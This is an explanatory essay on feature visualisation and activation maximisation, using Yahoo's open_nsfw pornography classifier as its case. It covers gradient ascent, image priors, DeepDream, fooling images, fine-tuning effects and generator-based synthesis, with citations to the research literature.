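# Feature visualisation of a pornography classifier, and what activation maximisation reveals about learned features

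## The classifier and the question

open_nsfw is an image classifier that Yahoo published in September 2016. It takes a picture and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the picture is to be pornographic. (NSFW stands for "not safe for work".) Anyone who holds the network's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, can also run it in reverse: keep the weights fixed, start from some image, and change the image in small steps that raise the network's response. Researchers call this activation maximisation. It works on any network for which one can compute how the response changes with the input, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out, and most neural networks meet that condition.

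open_nsfw meets it too. Active Archives' *NSFW "dreams"* (2016) records that Gabriel Goh, a PhD researcher, released images generated from the model in October 2016, within weeks of its publication. Goh (2016), in *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, calls the results "clearly pornographic". So the method works on a pornography classifier. What the pictures prove is a harder question. An image that pushes the score close to 1 is one input to which the network responds strongly, and it may or may not resemble whatever made the network flag somebody's holiday photograph.

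### From pixels to a score

To a computer, a colour picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. open_nsfw takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so each input is a list of 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights. It slides each filter across the picture, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left side and equal negative weights on its right acts as an edge detector, because its sum is large over a vertical boundary with light on the left and dark on the right, and zero over an evenly coloured patch, where the products cancel. Each filter's sums form a new grid, the next layer's filters run over the grids from the layer before, and so on. Between layers the network applies a simple non-linear step, usually replacing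 negative sums with zero. Without this step, the whole stack would reduce to a single weighted sum of the pixels.

Training sets the filters, and they tend to follow an order that Christoph Molnar describes in his textbook chapter *Learned Features*. The first layers detect edges and simple textures, later layers detect more complex textures and patterns, and the last convolutional layers detect objects and parts of objects. A final layer then connects these to the classes. Zhu and Cangelosi found much the same progression when they made pictures from MobileNet, a small convolutional network. The early layers produced striped edge patterns, the middle layers produced honeycombs and grids, and the layers near the end produced shapes resembling fur and eyes.

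A *neuron* is one filter at one position, and a *channel* is one filter's responses over the whole picture. A *unit* is either of these. A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image. A *feature* is the property of images, such as an edge, a texture or a body part, that a unit or combination of units responds to.

The *gradient* makes it practical to run the network in reverse. The gradient of an activation with respect to an image is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the activation would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single pass from the output back to the input. Training also uses backpropagation, but it keeps the images fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Activation maximisation freezes the weights and changes the image instead (Nguyen, Yosinski and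 Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*).

At the end of open_nsfw stand two units, one for "safe" and one for "NSFW". Their raw outputs are the *logits*, written here as $z_S$ and $z_N$. The *softmax* formula turns them into two probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_N = \frac{e^{z_N}}{e^{z_N}+e^{z_S}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_N-z_S)}}$$

The right-hand form shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. An NSFW logit of 4 and a safe logit of 1 give a probability of about 0.95, and so do an NSFW logit of 0 and a safe logit of −3. The NSFW unit responds strongly in the first case but hardly at all in the second, where the probability is high because the safe unit's output is so low.

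Maximising the probability can produce an image that merely suppresses the safe unit, rather than one that shows what the network counts as pornographic. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early application of the method to large image classifiers, maximised the raw class score. When they tried the probability instead, the results were "not visually prominent". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from logits, but they suggest another possible reason, that the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. Either way, an experimenter has to say which quantity the image maximises, and with two output units there are at least three candidates: the NSFW logit, the safe logit and the final probability.

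### What Yahoo built

Yahoo released the classifier on 30 September 2016, according to The Register's *Yahoo! couldn't! detect! hackers! in! its! network! but! can! spot! NSFW! smut!*. The engineers Jay Mahadeokar and Gerry Pesavento announced it in a blog post and wrote that they knew of no earlier open-source model for the task.

Mahadeokar and Pesavento compared six network designs and released a thin version of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. He, Zhang, Ren and colleagues introduced the ResNet design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). In a residual network, shortcut connections add a block's input to its output, so a block that computes $F(x)$ passes on $F(x)+x$. This keeps gradients from fading as they pass back through many layers.

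"Thin" means that each layer has half the usual number of filters. Since each filter also spans all the channels of the previous layer, halving the filters throughout cuts the number of weights to roughly a quarter. Wolfram lists 5,944,514 parameters for *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1*, while PyTorch lists 25,557,032 for a standard ResNet-50. Yahoo's engineers reported that the model was about 23 megabytes and took under half a second per image on an ordinary processor. They chose it as a good compromise between accuracy, size and running time.

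The network first learned to sort ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, into 1,000 categories. Mahadeokar and Pesavento then replaced the last layer, which had one output per category, with a two-node layer, and fine-tuned the network by training it further on Yahoo's own collection of NSFW and safe images. Fine-tuning changed every layer, though the new last layer learned at five times the rate of the others. The engineers also noticed that network designs that did better on ImageNet tended to classify pornography better after fine-tuning, which suggests that general-purpose features contribute substantially to the classifier's performance.

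That history makes the network's inner units harder to interpret. Many of them presumably began as detectors of things in ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuning may have left some nearly unchanged and repurposed others. Molnar mentions a network, trained on objects and then fine-tuned on scenes, in which a dog detector became a waterfall detector. A unit's original role is therefore a poor guide to what it detects now, so one has to examine the fine-tuned weights.

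Yahoo acknowledged in its documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that "defining NSFW material is subjective" and that an image objectionable in one setting may be fine in another. The engineers narrowed the task to pornographic images and excluded sketches, cartoons, text and graphic violence. They described the training labels as editorial but did not explain what rules the labellers followed.

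Yahoo suggested, as defaults, reading a score below 0.2 as probably safe and one above 0.8 as very probably NSFW, and left developers to decide how to divide the range between. At 0.8 the NSFW logit exceeds the safe one by about 1.4, and at 0.2 the safe logit is higher by the same amount. Yahoo did not guarantee the classifier's accuracy. It advised developers to collect a test set that reflects their own definition of NSFW, plot how many true cases and false alarms each threshold would yield, choose a threshold from the results, and have human moderators review borderline images.

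Yahoo archived the code repository on 18 October 2019, and it has been read-only since. A developer, TechnikEmpire, had offered Yahoo a smaller rival in *My NSFW model*, claiming about 99.1 per cent accuracy on some 24,000 images in the developer's own tests. The original weights are still available in ports to newer software. One of these, *Open-NSFW 2*, runs on the current Keras framework, and Ecosyste.ms shows changes to its code as late as August 2025.

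By default, the port prepares images the way Yahoo's code did: it resizes them to 256 by 256, saves them as JPEGs in memory and reloads them, crops the centre, swaps the order of the colour channels, and subtracts a fixed mean from each channel. In the documentation, the maintainer calls the JPEG step "mysterious" but finds that it makes a real difference to the output. A simpler preparation gives different probabilities from the same weights, so anyone comparing scores for synthesised images across versions of open_nsfw should first check how each version prepares them.

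### Why look inside the weights

Yahoo did not release the training images "due to the nature of the data", Mahadeokar and Pesavento wrote. This is understandable for a large collection of pornography, some of it perhaps from Yahoo's own users. But it means outsiders cannot examine the images and their labels, which would be the obvious way to find out what the classifier learned. They can study what Yahoo's labellers treated as pornographic only through its effect on the weights.

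One way to study that effect is to run photographs through the model and see which score high. This requires suitable photographs and *black-box access*, meaning access to the scores without the weights or gradients. However, a high score for a whole picture doesn't show which part of it caused the score. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a bird on a branch, where it is unclear whether a unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The problem is worse with pornographic photographs, since bare skin, certain poses, beds and indoor lighting plausibly appear together.

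Synthesis seems likely to do better on both counts. Olah and colleagues argue that an optimised image separates what causes a response from what only accompanies the cause, because optimisation does not favour adding a branch if only the bird raises the activation. Nguyen and colleagues cite another advantage, that the method can work without the training set, which makes it seem especially well suited to a model like open_nsfw.

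However, their claim holds only "given a strong image prior", a constraint that keeps the optimised image close to what natural images look like. This prior is often learned from another collection of photographs, so part of what appears in the finished picture may come from that collection. The weights also don't amount to a copy of Yahoo's data. The classifier learned whatever separated the pornographic images from the safe ones, so a feature can raise the NSFW score because it was common in the pornographic images or because it was rare in the safe ones, and a picture made from the weights will not show which.

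### Two questions about a flagged image

Suppose a website removes a photograph of a swimmer because open_nsfw scored it at 0.9. The swimmer might ask what sort of thing the classifier responds to, or might ask what it was in *this* photograph that produced the score. Olah and colleagues use separate names for the research on each. *Feature visualisation* generates examples of what a network, or some part of it, responds to in general. *Attribution* studies which part of a given example was responsible for the network's response to it. (They add that some earlier work used "feature visualisation" for what they call attribution, a trap for anyone reading the older papers.)

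Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of the class score with respect to the image both to visualise a class and to explain a single classification. To visualise a class, they started from a blank image and followed the gradient for many steps. To explain a single classification, they computed the gradient once, at the photograph being classified, and took its size at each pixel as that pixel's importance. The result is a *saliency map*, in which bright areas mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

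Their treatment of a simple case shows why two questions are needed. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S(I) = w \cdot I + b$. The gradient is then $w$ for every image, so every photograph has the same saliency map. The visualisation is also $w$, up to contrast: if one maximises the score minus a penalty $\lambda\lVert I\rVert^2$ that keeps the pixel values small, the best image is $w/2\lambda$. One picture would therefore answer both questions about the swimmer. In a deep network, the score is far from a weighted sum and the gradient differs from image to image, so the gradient at the swimmer's photograph may have little in common with the gradient at the image reached by maximising the score from a blank start.

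In practice, the methods also can't replace each other. *Open-NSFW 2* can use Grad-CAM, an attribution technique, to draw an overlay highlighting the regions of a photograph that led to the prediction. If the overlay covers the swimmer's torso, the swimmer learns which region mattered, but not whether the network responded there to skin colour, an outline or the absence of clothing. A feature visualisation might suggest candidates, since it shows textures and shapes that raise the score, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, affected this prediction.

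Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) acknowledged this gap in the team's feature visualisation work of the previous year, whose pictures of neurons had left out how those neurons "actually connect to what the network does in practice". The follow-up combined visualisation with other techniques to trace, for instance, how the detection of a floppy ear affects the final output. Molnar is more sceptical. He warns of an "illusion of interpretability", because channels interact in complicated ways, several may respond to the same thing, and many respond to nothing that people have a word for. On his account, a picture that looks like a dog's snout does not prove that the unit behind it detects snouts. The same caution applies to a unit in open_nsfw whose picture looks like a body part.

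## How gradient ascent makes a picture of a feature

Activation maximisation is an optimisation problem. Write $x$ for an image, treated as a list of numbers, and $a(x)$ for the activation of the unit under study. In the form that Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, gave the problem, the experimenter looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

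Here "arg max" means the input at which the expression in brackets is largest. $R(x)$ is a penalty, a number that grows as the image departs from what the experimenter will accept as a picture. For a deep network no formula gives $x^*$ directly, so one climbs towards it. Leaving the penalty aside for a moment, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\partial a/\partial x$ is the gradient and the weights stay frozen. With a penalty, one also subtracts $\eta\,\partial R/\partial x$ at each step.

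### A unit with two pixels

For example, a linear unit with two inputs and weights (3, −1) has activation $a(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$. For the starting image (0.1, 0.1), the activation is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The gradient is (3, −1), so a step size of 0.1 raises the first pixel by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.1. The new image is (0.4, 0.0), and its activation is 1.2.

The next step gives the image (0.7, −0.1) and an activation of 2.2. Every step adds 1 to the activation, because the gain is the step size times the squared length of the gradient, 0.1 × (9 + 1). After a hundred steps the image is (30.1, −9.9) and the activation is 100.2, and both would keep changing at the same rate with more steps. If 1 stands for full brightness, the first pixel is now about thirty times brighter than a screen can show. Most networks of this kind consist of weighted sums and a step that replaces negative values with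 zero, so within small regions they behave like this two-pixel unit, and their logits generally have no upper limit either.

The penalty $R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ stops the activation from rising indefinitely. Each step now shrinks the image by a tenth and then adds the same push as before. The image settles at (3, −1), where the shrinking and the push cancel out and the activation is 10. Doubling the penalty moves this point to (1.5, −0.5), the same pattern at half the contrast. So the penalty affects only the contrast of the pattern (first pixel bright, second dark, three to one), which comes from the weights.

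Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method and its name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). After every step they rescaled the image to a fixed length, the average for their training examples, instead of using a penalty. They pointed out that for a first-layer unit the best input is proportional to the filter, as in the two-pixel case. In deeper layers the gradient changes as the image changes, so the climb takes many steps and may end on a local peak, an image that no small change improves although a better one exists.

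To see how much the starting image matters, Erhan and colleagues ran the ascent from nine random images for each unit, in three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, though, the results no longer matched. open_nsfw takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so one picture from one start is a poor basis for saying what one of its units responds to. Yosinski and colleagues ran the ascent from several starts and took the variation among the results as a sign of which changes the unit tolerates.

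### Why the plain method produces noise

Simonyan and colleagues already included a squared-length penalty in their ascent from a blank image. Their network was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The resulting pictures contain recognisable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, sometimes repeated across the frame, but they did not report how confidently the network classified these pictures.

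To find out, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune repeated the procedure with minor changes in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They used gradient ascent to raise the softmax probability of a chosen class to 99.99 per cent. Most of the resulting images, which they named "fooling images", were unrecognisable. Adding constraints such as the length penalty, which they called regularisation, made the images easier to recognise but slightly lowered the network's confidence.

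Fooling images can be made without gradients. In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues used evolutionary algorithms, which change an image at random and keep the change if the network's score for some class goes up. They mainly targeted AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. When every pixel could change separately, 20,000 generations produced static that scored at least 99 per cent for 45 of the 1,000 classes, though the median score across classes was only about 22 per cent. They then used a small pattern-generating function to draw the image, so random changes affected shapes and repetitions instead of single pixels. The median score rose to 88 per cent within 5,000 generations, similar to the score for natural photographs.

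Some of these patterned images slightly resemble their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Evolution only had to produce what distinguishes a class from the others, not the whole object. Deleting some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence a little, so extra copies add to the score. A body part that appears twelve times in an image synthesised from a pornography classifier would therefore not mean that the training photographs looked like that.

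Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that meaningless images score so highly because a classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, by drawing boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be much larger than the part of it that training photographs occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets a confident score however strange it looks. A model that also learned $p(x)$, the probability of meeting such an image, could discount it. open_nsfw has only two outputs, whose probabilities sum to one, so it must score even pure static as some mixture of "safe" and "NSFW".

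The large number of inputs makes the problem worse. In an invented example, a linear unit has 150,528 weights, one for each number in an open_nsfw image, with an average size of 0.01. If every input shifts by 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the activation rises by about 1,505, but nobody would notice the change in the picture. Nguyen and colleagues cite related work that attributes the large regions of high confidence to this combination of local linearity and very many dimensions.

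They also found it harder to make fooling images for dogs and cats, which fill many closely related ImageNet classes. One of their two explanations is that a fooling image for one breed has to score higher for that breed than for all the similar ones. If that is right, a two-class network should be among the easier ones to fool, but this is an inference, as their experiments did not include one. Retraining the ImageNet network on fooling images cut its median confidence in new ones from 88 to 12 per cent, but fifteen rounds of retraining did not protect a digit classifier.

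Researchers have proposed two explanations for why the noise from gradient ascent is so fine-grained. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues point to layers that skip positions as they slide their filters, or that pool neighbouring values into one, because backpropagation through such layers leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively propose an explanation based on how strongly different filters activate. In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five filters for the broadest stripes had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five filters for the finest stripes. Later layers may need larger weights on the fine-stripe filters for both kinds to have an effect, and those weights would amplify fine detail when the gradient travels back.

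Both ideas concern the gradient, which evolutionary search doesn't use. So they can explain the texture of the noise, but not why an unrecognisable image can get a near-certain score.

### Image priors designed by hand

An image prior steers the ascent away from such inputs. *Feature Visualization* observes that most notable papers in the field offered a new form of regularisation as a main point, and its timeline from 2009 to 2016 is largely a list of these regularisation methods. The simpler priors are hand-written rules, each targeting a particular defect.

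The squared-length penalty, or *L2 decay*, shrinks all the pixel values a little at every step, which keeps a few extreme values from dominating the picture. It does not remove fine noise of modest contrast.

Every few steps, the program blurs the image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. This removes patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next and leaves broad shapes nearly intact. Yosinski and colleagues got their best single set of results with a slight blur every fourth step.

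*Total variation* works through the penalty instead. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, for instance as

$$R(x) = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \left[(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. A row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 costs three units, and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 costs only one, although both contain the same amount of light. But the second row still costs something, and it is just an edge. Blurring and total variation both suppress real edges along with the noise, as *Feature Visualization* notes. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but spares sharp boundaries, does slightly better.

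*Jitter* means shifting the image by a random few pixels before each step. A one-pixel shift leaves an eye recognisable, but it removes the effect of a checkerboard that raises the activation only when it lines up with the network's grid. Over many steps, the changes that would build up the checkerboard tend to cancel out. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rescaled them by up to 5 per cent, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and then shifted them again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

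Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples. In *Fourier parameterisation*, the program adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, which slows the growth of fine ripples compared with ordinary ascent. Fine detail still appears if the gradient keeps pointing towards it. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the change only speeds up the ascent or also leads it to a different maximum. The technique is still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi start from random wave strengths, apply a random shift, rotation or rescaling at each of 1,000 steps, and convert the result back to pixels at the end.

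In their 2017 recipe, Olah and colleagues also removed the correlations between colours, which they measured on the network's training set. Yahoo kept its classifier's training set private, so anyone following the recipe for open_nsfw would have to measure the correlations on other photographs. This is probably harmless if the photographs are ordinary, but it means that even a hand-designed prior can bring in outside data.

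Priors also let the experimenter's taste affect the picture. Yosinski and colleagues combined L2 decay and blurring with two rules that blank out unimportant pixels. They tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and kept four. For the same "gorilla" unit, one combination gives sparse patches, another gives fine lines, and another gives soft, broad shapes. They recommend viewing all four together, which is sensible because the differences must come from the settings. They also report that people can usually guess the class from the pictures. This is less impressive given that they chose the settings partly because the pictures were recognisable. But that choice doesn't fully explain the result, since blurring alone cannot produce a gorilla.

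The main advantage of hand-designed priors as evidence is that they contain assumptions about neighbouring pixels and contrast but none about objects. Generator networks can serve as much stronger priors and produce more realistic pictures, but they lack this advantage because they learn from photographs what images look like.

### Dumbbells with arms

The best-known finding from a class picture depends on this point. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesised images for various classes from random noise. Their prior required the image to share simple statistics with natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells, each with a muscular arm attached.

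Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Their prior contained no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the network's weights. This makes the arms stronger evidence of what the network learned than they would be with a prior learned from photographs of people, which could have added them.

The case also qualifies Olah and colleagues' argument that optimisation separates causes from what merely accompanies them. An arm only accompanies a dumbbell in the world, but the pictures suggest that arm-like shapes had become a cause of the network's score, because adding them raised the activation. Synthesis can expose a misleading association that the network has learned, but the association stays in the picture, and only a person who knows what a dumbbell is can see that the arm doesn't belong.

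The fault was easy to recognise because everyone agrees that arms are not part of a dumbbell. If a picture made from a pornography classifier contained folds of bedding, the bedding might have contributed to the score in the same way as the arms. But people would find it harder to say whether the classifier had made a mistake, because Yahoo never defined pornography as precisely as a dumbbell is defined.

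The post reports no follow-up test, such as comparing the network's scores for photographs of dumbbells on a rack and of arms without dumbbells. Without such a test, the pictures show that arms can raise the score, but not how often the network misses a dumbbell lying on the floor.

### DeepDream

The same post introduced the technique that people now call DeepDream. It uses gradient ascent, but with a different starting point and a different objective. The experimenter begins with a photograph instead of noise, and picks a whole layer instead of one unit. If $a_k(x)$ is the activation of the $k$-th neuron in that layer, the quantity to maximise is the sum of the squares:

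$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k a_k(x)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_k a_k(x)\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x}$$

(The half only tidies the derivative.) Because the activations are squared, each neuron's gradient in the right-hand expression is multiplied by the neuron's current activation. For the same slope, a neuron with an activation of 5 pushes the image five times as hard as one with an activation of 1, and a neuron with an activation of 0 doesn't push at all. Whatever the layer already detects in the photograph therefore grows, which raises its activation and makes it push harder. Mordvintsev and colleagues give the example of a cloud that looks slightly like a bird, which after enough rounds becomes a detailed bird.

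The experimenter chooses a layer and shrinks the photograph. The program shifts the small image a few pixels at random and runs it through the network up to the chosen layer. It then computes the gradient using the activations as weights, changes the image by a small step along that gradient, and undoes the shift. After a number of steps, it enlarges the image, restores the photographic detail lost in shrinking, and starts again at the larger size. Using several scales matters because a filter covers a fixed number of pixels. On the small copy, an eye 40 pixels wide takes up a large part of the scene, and at full size the same filters add small eyes on top of what is already there. *Feature Visualization* credits the random shifts and the multiple scales to 2015 work by Mordvintsev and colleagues.

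The starting photograph influences what emerges because it determines which neurons are active. In the post's examples, horizons filled with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. The network mattered just as much as the photograph. One trained mostly on animal pictures filled clouds with animals. Mordvintsev and colleagues also ran the process repeatedly on its own output, zooming in a little each time. They started this from random noise, which removed the photograph's influence altogether.

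*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) classes methods like DeepDream as "caricaturization", separate from activation maximisation, because they exaggerate what is already in an image, as a caricature does with a face. When DeepDream is applied to a middle layer of a classifier like Yahoo's, the objective includes neither the NSFW logit nor the safe one. The shapes it exaggerates are ones the layer detects, but later layers may count them towards "NSFW", towards "safe" or towards neither. To learn which, one has to maximise a logit or measure how the score changes.

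### What the layers show

The kind of picture produced depends largely on which layer the experimenter picks. In the DeepDream examples, low layers covered the photograph with strokes and simple ornament, while high layers produced whole objects. Pictures of single units show the same progression from simple to complex, and other methods support it.

A first-layer filter takes the three colour values of each pixel as input, so one can display its weights directly as a small colour image, without synthesising one. The course notes *Visualizing and Understanding* compare such images for AlexNet, two ResNets and a DenseNet, and find much the same set in each: edges at various angles, blobs and pairs of opposing colours. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) altered single pixels and measured the effect on each block of layers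 in VGG-16, another standard convolutional network. In the first block, the effect differed markedly between the red, green and blue channels. By the fourth block, the maps for the three channels looked alike, which suggests that colour itself had lost most of its importance there.

The middle and later layers contain detectors for things that nobody labelled. Yosinski and colleagues found channels for faces, shoulders and text in a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, none of which is "face" or "text". One channel in the last convolutional layer responded to human faces, a cat's face and lions' faces, and it kept responding as a person moved in front of a webcam. They think the network learned to detect faces because a face helps it decide on other labels. Pictures from later layers also varied more from one run to the next, and the variation increased sharply between the last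 convolutional layer and the layer after it. They took this to mean that the later units tolerate more kinds of change in the input.

Pictures from late layers also need more care because the units there often respond to more than one thing. Judging by the nine photographs that activated it most, Yosinski and colleagues would have called one channel a dog-face detector. Those photographs contained no flowers, but the channel's optimised images contained hints of them, and the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues found this by synthesising several images at once, with an extra term in the objective that rewards differences between them. A single picture might have shown only the cats. The extra term can also put unrelated things, such as stray eyes, into the images because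 it pushes them to differ.

Architecture seems to affect the pictures too. Zhu and Cangelosi made class pictures from several networks trained on ImageNet. MobileNet tended to fill the frame with small repeated motifs, such as a cluster of ladybirds, while ResNet50V2, a close relative of the design that Yahoo thinned down, gave sharper and more coherent shapes. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the difference to ResNet50V2's shortcut connections. This is plausible, but the networks also differ about sixfold in size, and comparing the pictures by eye cannot separate the two causes.

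### A classifier that learned two tasks

All these studies used networks trained for one task. open_nsfw learned to classify ImageNet images first and pornography second, which raises the question of what survives the second round of training. *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training* (Punjabi and Katsaggelos, 2017) shows class pictures made at successive stages of such a process.

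Punjabi and Katsaggelos used VGG-16 and four ImageNet classes: tree frog, flamingo, pool table and hamburger. One copy of the network started from random weights, and the other from weights trained on all 1,000 classes. They replaced the second copy's output layer with a new four-output layer, much as Yahoo's engineers put a two-output layer on their network. Both copies were then trained on the same 4,800 photographs and tested for accuracy on another 400. When generating the pictures, Punjabi and Katsaggelos kept the pixel values within the normal range and applied a median filter, which is similar to blurring, every four steps.

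The copy that started from random weights reached 93 per cent accuracy, but its pictures stayed crude. Early in training, the tree frog was a set of green lines, the flamingo some pink shapes and the pool table a horizontal coloured stripe. The pictures later became more complex but still did not resemble the objects. The copy with ImageNet training reached 96 per cent, and its pictures were richer, with something like frog eyes and rows of red balls on felt. They were still simpler than the original 1,000-class network's pictures of the same four classes, which showed clear eyes, necks, balls and buns. Punjabi and Katsaggelos conclude that a network develops features just complex enough for its task, even if it previously learned a harder one.

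Green lines are nearly enough to tell these four classes apart, but among 1,000 classes they can't distinguish a tree frog from a lizard or a leaf. The evidence is limited to one run of each kind, which the researchers judged by eye, and they made pictures only of the four outputs. Those pictures could have become simpler because training erased the detailed features inside the network, or because the features were still there and the new outputs made little use of them. Pictures of the hidden layers would have helped to show which happened.

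When the second copy trained for too long, its accuracy fell from 96 to 93 per cent, and parts of one class began to appear in pictures of others. Frog eyes appeared in other classes, for example, and pink necks in the pool table. Punjabi and Katsaggelos think this may be a sign of overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples at the expense of new ones, but they say this needs more testing. If they are right, an out-of-place object in a fine-tuned classifier's picture of a class may reflect how long the network trained rather than an association in the photographs.

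These studies support only inferences about the hidden layers of open_nsfw. Its first layers should show edges and colour blobs much like those of any ImageNet network, since these features are useful for almost any task and fine-tuning is unlikely to have replaced them. The middle layers should show textures, including fur, foliage and fabric left over from ImageNet and perhaps some that shifted towards skin and hair. The last convolutional layers should show parts of bodies. Some of these features may predate the pornography training, since Yosinski and colleagues found faces and shoulders in a network that was not trained to find people. Other late units probably still respond to dogs or vehicles and have little effect on either output.

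For that reason, a picture of a face or a bare shoulder from one of these layers would be weak evidence about what Yahoo's labellers considered pornographic. The unit might produce the same picture in a network that had never processed a pornographic image. A fair test would compare each unit's picture before and after fine-tuning and check how strongly the unit influences the two logits.

Punjabi and Katsaggelos's result suggests that pictures of the outputs will be fairly simple, because separating two classes takes less detail than separating 1,000. But their four classes were easy to tell apart by colour alone. Separating pornography from beach photographs, portraits and medical images is harder, so the NSFW output may have had to rely on more detail than a network needs to tell a flamingo from a hamburger.

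## Images generated from Yahoo's classifier

Goh searched only among the pictures that a generator network could produce, instead of using hand-written priors such as blurring or jitter. A generator network turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The technique comes from *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016). It gives far more lifelike results than hand-written priors do, but some of what a picture shows may come from the generator and not from Yahoo's classifier.

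### Searching among pictures that a generator can draw

The generator's input is its *code*, written here as $y$, and $G(y)$ is the picture it draws from that code. If $\Phi_h$ stands for the activation of the unit $h$ under study, the task is to find

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\big)$$

The last term is a penalty on large codes. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and only the code changes. At each step, backpropagation computes the slope of the activation with respect to each pixel, then continues through the generator to compute the slope with respect to each number in the code. The ascent can change the pixels only in ways that a change in the code can produce, even if other changes would raise the activation more. This rules out most of the static that plain gradient ascent produces.

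A generator can also rule out images one would want to see. The two-pixel unit described earlier had weights (3, −1), and plain ascent made its first pixel bright and its second dark. Suppose a generator takes a single number as its code and always draws two equal pixels, so that $G(y) = (y, y)$. The activation is then $3y - y = 2y$, and ascent raises it by brightening both pixels. The finished picture shows two bright pixels because the generator forces them to match, although the unit responds best when the second one is dark.

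Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained the generator on ImageNet photographs. They fed each photograph to CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, recorded the activations in one hidden layer, and trained the generator to reconstruct the photograph from those activations alone. The reconstruction had to match the original's pixels, produce similar features in CaffeNet, and fool a discriminator, a second network that was learning to distinguish reconstructions from photographs. The word "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" (GAN) refers to this competition between the two networks.

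Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained on four of CaffeNet's layers. With codes from the convolutional layers, the ascent produced repeated fragments. They suggest this happens because each number in such a code controls only a small patch, so no single number determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. Codes from the later, fully connected layers, which describe the whole picture, gave much more coherent results. The first fully connected layer gave the best results and became the standard choice.

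The penalty on the code is slight, with $\lambda$ = 0.005. Nguyen and colleagues also clipped the code. They computed codes for a set of real photographs, measured how much each number varied, and kept every number in the synthesised code between zero and three standard deviations. In their judgement this greatly improved the pictures. Goh describes his own procedure as projected gradient descent, which works the same way: take a step, then move any number that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit. (He speaks of descent because he wrote the problem as minimising a quantity.)

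Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty, the step size and the number of steps by trying random combinations and keeping the one that produced the best-looking pictures. Human taste therefore affects these images, as it did with the hand-written priors.

### Nguyen's own tests of the method

A generator trained on photographs might reproduce some of them. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this by comparing synthesised pictures with the most similar training photographs of the same class, measuring similarity by pixels and by activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no sign of copying. Copying is less of a concern with open_nsfw in one respect, because the generator was not trained on Yahoo's collection. ImageNet has categories for swimwear and underwear but none for pornography, although a web collection of that size may well include some nudity.

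The pictures could reflect the generator rather than the unit being visualised. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered copies. They cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. With the same generator, units trained on shuffled photographs produced cut-up objects, units trained on swapped colours produced wrongly coloured ones, and units trained on blurred photographs produced washed-out ones. A generator that made every picture look like an ordinary photograph could not have produced these differences.

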